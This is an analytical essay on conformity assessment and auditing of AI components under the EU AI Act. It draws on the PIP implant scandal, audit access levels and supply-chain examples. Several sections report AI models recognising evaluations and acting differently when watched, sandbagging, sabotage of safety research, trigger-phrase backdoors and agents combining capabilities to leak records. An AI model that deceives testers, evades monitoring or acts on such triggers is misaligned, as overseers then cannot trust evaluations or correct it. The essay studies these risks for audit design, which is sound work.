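Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system under the EU's medical device directive. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. PIP's founder admitted to police that employees had hidden the evidence before TÜV's visits.

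Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV had visited PIP eight times and announced each visit in advance. It had never examined business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

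The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. They did have to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court held that national law governs when a notified body is liable to patients.

An audit of a quality system examines how a company says it works and whether its records match. TÜV could find that PIP had a procedure for checking incoming gel, that staff had signed the forms and that the forms named the right material. A laboratory test of one implant would have examined the gel itself. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices or of the production process.

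The AI Act adopts only part of this solution. Under Annex VII, a notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality system and may run additional tests on the AI system. The Act does not require the body to run those tests or to arrive unannounced.

A trained model is easier to check than an implant in one respect. Every copy of a model is identical, so an assessor needs to test only one, and a digital fingerprint can show whether a customer received the same version. An implant maker can switch gels between batches. The nearest equivalent for a model is an unreported update, which comparing fingerprints would reveal.

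The development records are easier to falsify. A supplier could claim to have trained a detector on 50,000 images from sawmills when it had bought 5,000 and copied each one ten times with small changes. An auditor who read only the data policy would not notice, but one who checked the photographers' invoices or tested the detector on new pictures from a sawmill might.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

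ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A company that wants a certificate has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, and correct problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

Certifiers can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 concerns organisational matters and does not make a body competent to assess technical systems. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification, for notified bodies that carry out the AI Act's own assessment procedure.

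Suppose the supplier of the person detector has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor may have looked at the records of the latest retraining, found a risk assessment, a test report and a signed approval, and concluded that the supplier followed its procedure. The auditor did not have to run the detector to do this. If the supplier had decided that finding 90 per cent of people was good enough, the records could be in order even though the detector was too unreliable to stop a saw. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's sites or products, so a buyer has to check its scope.

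ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification to it provides no presumption of conformity. The standard lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, whereas the Act requires a quality system that ensures each high-risk product meets the legal requirements. This difference is one reason for writing prEN 18286.

The certificate is still useful to an integrator because it suggests that the supplier keeps records, investigates complaints and controls changes, all of which matter when a component needs retraining. It gives the saw maker reason to expect that the supplier can answer questions about its data.

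### Too heavy or too thin?

Many AI medical devices have to meet both device law and the AI Act, and industry regards much of this as duplication, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). MedTech Europe says that late standards and unclear guidance also make it hard to plan investments. The European Union acknowledges that the burden has been heavier than expected.

The amendments reduce some duplication. A manufacturer can include the Act's quality procedures in its existing quality system. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where the Act's requirements can be relaxed because a Section A law already provides equal protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, however, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself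 more time.

Some want to go further and move medical devices to Section B, as the EU did with machinery. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, according to *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026). Members of the European Parliament considered a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The final amendments left medical devices in Section A.

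The complaint about duplication is convincing where two laws require the same document, but weaker where the AI Act adds something new. Most product laws predate the AI Act, and Jacobs and colleagues observe that their drafters mostly did not consider that the products might contain AI. For instance, a toy directive does not require manufacturers to check whether training images included children with dark skin. Moving a product to Section B need not lower protection if the product's own law gains equivalent requirements by a fixed date. Machinery has such a date, but aircraft, trains and cars do not.

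Other critics think the Act does too little about how components work together. Davis and colleagues write that the Act calls for audits of quality management but gives little guidance on where in a system to audit, who should do it and what to examine. They also find it unclear how much an integrator has to change before taking on legal obligations. A list on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange documents, includes planned guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, which may answer some of these questions.

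Jacobs and colleagues raise a related problem with the product route. Whether AI in a product is high-risk depends on how the product law classified that product, usually before anyone thought of adding AI to it. If a learned component makes a previously harmless product dangerous, the product's classification does not automatically change.

The Act partly addresses integration. The technical documentation must describe how the AI system interacts with other hardware and software, and how the provider used or modified any pretrained models from other companies. The provider must also assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. A good notified body could use these requirements to ask the lift maker how quickly the doors reopen after the sensor detects someone, and what happens when sunlight shines into the camera.

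But a less thorough assessor could accept a general description of the interfaces. A rule like the one for application conditions in the railway standard EN 50129 would require the lift maker to list each of the door sensor's limits, such as the minimum light level, and show for each whether the lift's own lamp, the building's owner or the maintenance firm keeps the sensor within it.

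## A general-purpose model supplied to many products

A lift maker can ask its supplier to list a door sensor's limits because both firms know what the sensor is for. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its model will be used for, because it supplies the same model, which can do many tasks, for many different products. Most general-purpose models are language models, which take in text and write text in reply.

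Davis and colleagues give the example of a commercial language model that summarizes patient records for a second model, which predicts clinical risk. In a hypothetical version of this chain, a developer trains the language model and runs it on its own servers. A tool maker sends it each patient's record with instructions and gets back a half-page summary. Another firm's predictor uses the summary to estimate the patient's risk of serious bleeding. Doctors consult the estimate before they prescribe, but nobody in the chain can inspect all of it.

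| Organisation | What it can inspect | What it usually can't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, internal test results | How doctors use the summaries, and what happens to the patients |
| Tool maker | Its own software and instructions, and the model's replies | The weights and the training data |
| Predictor's maker | Its own model and the data it learned from | How the summaries come about |
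| Hospital | Full records, summaries, risk scores and outcomes | Anything inside either model |

Suppose the tool maker checks 1,000 patient summaries, each containing 20 facts, and finds 200 errors, so the summaries are 99 per cent accurate. But ten of those errors are omissions of a blood-thinning drug that appears only in a scanned letter. If 40 of the 1,000 patients take such drugs, the predictor underestimates the risk for a quarter of the people it is most important to identify. Correcting the other 190 errors would raise the accuracy to 99.95 per cent without making those ten patients any safer.

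The predictor's maker may have tested it on drug lists that pharmacists had typed in, so its accuracy figure could also be right. Zheng and colleagues, who write about vehicles and drones, want a learned component to pass on the evidence for each output and to report when it can't determine an answer. Here, each statement in the summary could link to a page of the record, and the summary could include the entry "drug list incomplete" when a letter is unreadable. The predictor would need a rule for handling that entry.

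### When the developer changes or withdraws the model

Developers often keep an old version of a model available for a while after releasing a new one. The tool maker can keep using the version it tested only until the developer retires it.

A new version of the model might write shorter summaries that doctors prefer, but leave out normal findings such as "no history of stomach ulcers". If the predictor treats a missing entry as unknown, its scores will change even though the predictor itself has not. This resembles the earlier example of the more accurate distance model that made a pedestrian detector worse. To check for this, the tool maker can run several hundred stored records through both versions, send both sets of summaries to the predictor and compare the scores. The tool maker needs help from the predictor's maker and enough notice from the developer to do this.

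A developer can cut off access to a model without notice. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm could appeal only through an online form. Aircraft parts already installed keep working after the FAA cancels their standard, but a model on the developer's servers stops for every customer at once when the developer withdraws it. The hospital therefore needs a fallback in which doctors read the full record, and the predictor must give no score if the summary is empty.

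A tool maker can avoid suddenly losing access to a model by choosing one with downloadable weights. It can then freeze one version and check its fingerprint, but it also becomes responsible for running the model securely and keeping track of newly discovered faults.

### Mökander's three audits

Jakob Mökander and colleagues propose examining such models in three audits that inform one another. Davis and colleagues describe the version in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2025).

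- The governance audit examines the developer: where its data come from, what it documents, and how it decides who gets access to the model. The hospital would want to know how much warning customers get before a change.
- The model audit examines the model before anyone builds it into a product, including how the training data affected it. An auditor might measure how often it invents facts when summarising long documents.
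- The application audit examines a product built for a particular task. Here the auditor would compare the summaries with the full records.

This division has the same economic appeal as modular approval of avionics. One governance audit and one model audit could serve thousands of customers, while each product would need only its own application audit. The savings depend on auditors stating the limits of the model audit clearly enough for a tool maker to check them.

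None of the three would necessarily find the missing drugs. The model auditor may never have tested the model on scanned letters. An application auditor who looked only at the summariser might accept 99 per cent accuracy, because the seriousness of an omission depends on the predictor. The hospital or the tool maker has to make the application audit broad enough to cover both the summariser and the predictor.

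Outside suppliers also limit what an auditor can examine. When Mökander and Floridi audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, external partners had supplied some of the data and models. According to Davis and colleagues, this restricted what the company and its auditors could examine.

### Access for auditors

An outsider who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies has black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and the numbers it computes between input and output. This lets the auditor calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, look for internal signs of a behaviour, and retrain a copy to bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not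 remove. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

If a model gives dangerous advice only when a prompt contains one rare phrase, an auditor could ask 10,000 ordinary questions without seeing a failure. The results would be good evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions, but they would not show how it responds to the phrase.

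Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records of use contain customers' private information. These are stronger arguments for controlling access than for refusing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Financial auditors and companies that test computer security already work under similar restrictions.

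For the hospital tool, the developer's documentation would probably be more useful than the model's weights. It would be hard to tell from billions of numbers why the tool misses drugs mentioned in scanned letters, but the developer's own tests on scanned documents might reveal the problem immediately.

Outside reviewers sometimes get much less access than Casper and colleagues recommend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, the reviewers kept all their conclusions, and they expected later reviews to have different terms. Such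 a review can find weaknesses in the company's reasoning, but it can't establish whether the company has described its model correctly.

### Graded levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far readers can rely on the result.

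| Level | What distinguishes it | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which still relies heavily on information from the company | Feasible; recommended for all such developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
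| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level in aviation depends on the harm a failure could cause, whereas an AAL grades the audit. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's safeguards are poor, so the hospital has to read the audit's conclusions as well as its level.

Brundage and colleagues want to audit whole companies because they think it is a mistake to judge overall risk from one component alone. A model can also cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Their audits would cover computer security, staff decisions and internal use of AI, as well as tests of the model.

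Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. A change to the model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Auditing would therefore combine occasional thorough audits with reviews after major releases and continuous automatic checks. This would help the hospital only if the tool maker learned that a finding had lapsed, since it may have quoted that finding in its own safety case.

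The paper also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal, but the case of TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants supports the demand that auditors choose their own tests. An AAL-4 audit of the developer would still not reveal whether the summaries contain what the bleeding predictor needs.

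### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

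The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then also evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it fail), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. No notified body examines the model, and the provider gets no certificate for it. But the European Commission can itself evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code.

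A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the code requires evaluations for systemic risk to be scientifically rigorous and to minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Providers must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

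Davis and colleagues think the Act leaves too much of the work to firms that build on these models. That complaint is somewhat too strong if the hospital tool is high-risk, because the tool maker can then also rely on the Act's rule that suppliers must agree in writing to help. But the tool maker may learn from general documentation only that the model can read scanned pages, not how often it misses a drug on one.

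A tool maker that trains the model further on medical texts could become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the further training uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, which few tool makers could afford. As with the FDA's clearances, the legal assessment for medical use covers the finished tool.

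### When a model recognises a test

Components are tested to predict how they will behave in use, and deception, a concern in the code, can make those predictions wrong. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it, as American authorities revealed in 2015. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text contains descriptions of AI tests and many test scenarios look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

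The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

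Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If it behaves in use as it does in the test, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. Now suppose its reasoning mentions a test in 960 of those runs. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it has such thoughts and never has them in ordinary use. Only the other 40 runs are then evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound rises to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

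The real effect is probably smaller, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to identify cases in which awareness affected a choice. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge model scored the evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer cheema reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The writer objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. This is a serious gap, because an assessor can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is biased.

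Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes signs inside an Anthropic model that it had done this without mentioning it in its reasoning. The post also says that Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

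One response is to measure how well a model can tell a test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which examined whether the models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. If a model can't distinguish the simulation from real work, its good behaviour there is better evidence of how it would behave in real use.

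The hospital has an easier option because it is concerned about omitted facts rather than sabotage. It could run the tool on every new record for a month without showing the results to doctors, while pharmacists compared a sample of the summaries with the full records. The model would receive the same requests as in normal use, so they would contain no obvious sign of a test. The sample would include scanned letters as often as they occur in practice.

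### Few published audits examine integration

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents to find the 58 in their review of audits that look beyond the model. They sorted the places where integration can fail into three groups, each of which has an equivalent in the hospital chain:

- Between components of one AI system: for instance, the software that sends the record to the model might cut off its last pages.
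- Between one system and its surroundings: doctors might read only the summary and stop opening the record.
- Between two or more AI systems: the summaries might lack something the predictor needs.

Useful audits of the connection between AI systems were the hardest to find. Only 17 of the 58 documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, and these tended to examine the developer's model and the customer's product separately. Developers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a problem through the whole chain.

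Most of the audits also measured familiar qualities. Forty documents assessed technical performance, often that of the model alone. One audit of software for detecting skin cancer was presented as an examination of systems but reported only how well the models classified images. Only six documents assessed compatibility, or whether the connections between parts work. Five assessed completeness, such as whether a model receives every category of data it needs, and four assessed whether someone clearly had the authority to supervise the system and override it. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that only 3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the full system.

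Fifteen of the documents involved outside suppliers in the audit, which helps explain the gap. An auditor who can't get information from the developer will measure whatever is available at the customer's premises.

The review covers published work, and its searches ended in November 2024. It left out ISO and IEEE standards and probably missed much of what companies do privately, so it can't show how often hospitals test their tools together. Researchers have begun to fill the gap. Davis and colleagues cite work by Hopkins and others, who represent an AI supply chain as a network and calculate how a change by the developer affects downstream products.

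### A theorem about combining safe parts

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for examining components together. Its theorem shows that when some capabilities make others available, two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. Its one rule is that anything with both u₁ and u₂ also has f.

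1. The first component has only u₁. The rule needs both capabilities, so it adds nothing, and the component can't reach f.
2. The second component has only u₂, and can't reach f for the same reason.
3. Together they have u₁ and u₂. The rule now applies, and the combination can do f.

The failure requires a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, the combination could reach only what at least one component could reach alone, and checking each component separately would be enough.

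In the hospital, one AI agent might be able to read patient records and another to send email to outside addresses. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first passes text to the second. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades, and presents the result as a precise version of this idea for AI agents.

The theorem's model fits real agents only roughly. It assumes that a system either has a capability or lacks it, but a real agent may complete a task on three attempts out of ten. It also assumes that a capability lasts forever once acquired, but a password can expire and an administrator can withdraw permission. These simplifications work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent has access to email. They work much less well for the missing blood thinners, where the danger depends on how often the summary omits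 a drug.

The model also allows combined components to pool everything they have. An engineer can prevent this by blocking text from passing between the two agents, or by requiring a person to approve every outside email. Spera is therefore wrong to suggest that better component design can't help. The theorem only rules out checking each component without regard to the others. An interface contract for the agent that reads records could include the assumption that the agent's output never reaches anything that can send email, and the integrator would have to ensure this.

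Spera's method checks a combination by listing the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then seeing whether the combined system contains any of them. This would work if the list of rules were complete. But engineers can only list interactions they have thought of, which was also the difficulty with Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks.

Spera analysed 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint precondition in 42.6 per cent of them. An automatic rule identified most of these cases, and human annotators checked a sample. The figure suggests that joint preconditions are common, but it doesn't measure danger, because it includes harmless cases such as needing both a flight search and a hotel search to calculate a holiday's price.

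Some of the paper's other results need correction. According to one theorem, the gain from adding capabilities together never exceeds the sum of the gains from adding them separately. The three-capability example contradicts this, because starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability separately but add three together. The paper uses this theorem to guarantee that a simple step-by-step method of acquiring capabilities comes close to the best result, so that guarantee fails too. The paper's central theorem does not depend on the false one.

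### Repositories of certified modules

If AI agents are to assemble software from parts, one precaution is to restrict them to parts that people have examined. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes a catalogue for this purpose. A module would pass through four stages:

1. Automatic checks confirm where the code came from, what other code it needs, and whether someone else can rebuild it with the same result.
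2. People review its security, including ways in which someone could abuse it.
3. Testers run it in an isolated environment with typical settings.
4. The repository assigns an assurance level and publishes the module with a machine-readable description of its origin, interface contract, required permissions and dependencies.

An AI agent could then choose only modules from the catalogue and combine them only as their contracts allow.

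Enyedi bases the case on attacks through trusted software suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building an update, which about 18,000 organisations then downloaded. The update had a genuine signature, so checking the signature alone did not reveal the malicious code. If an independent party had rebuilt the update from the original source code, the two versions would have differed.

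The argument is less convincing for XZ Utils, a compression library on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. An attacker spent years gaining its maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in test files. Enyedi expects trial runs and reviews by several people to stop such an attack. But this backdoor activated only in certain builds for certain computers, so a trial run under other conditions could have missed it.

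Enyedi describes a design but reports no working repository or measurements, so nobody knows how many modules reviewers could handle or how many faults they would find. Microsoft's Azure Verified Modules show that a company can maintain a curated catalogue for one purpose, setting up cloud services. A general catalogue would need many more reviewers and would have to examine new versions quickly enough to keep developers from going elsewhere. Machine-checked proofs that are easier to produce, such as those Claude wrote for 123 libraries, could replace some of the reviewers' work.

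The catalogue could also help with Spera's problem. If every module's description listed the permissions it needs, an assembly tool could block a connection between a module that reads patient records and one that sends email, though someone would still have to write the rule that forbids the combination.

In the hospital chain, the conventional parts are the best candidates for the catalogue, such as the program that extracts text from scanned letters and the one that passes summaries to the predictor. Reviewers could read their code, test them on damaged scans and require the text extractor to report pages it can't read. They couldn't treat the language model the same way, because it has no code that explains its summaries, and its developer can replace it on the servers where it runs. The catalogue could record which version of the model the tool maker had tested, and the assembly tool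 could block any other version until someone had repeated the tests with the predictor attached.
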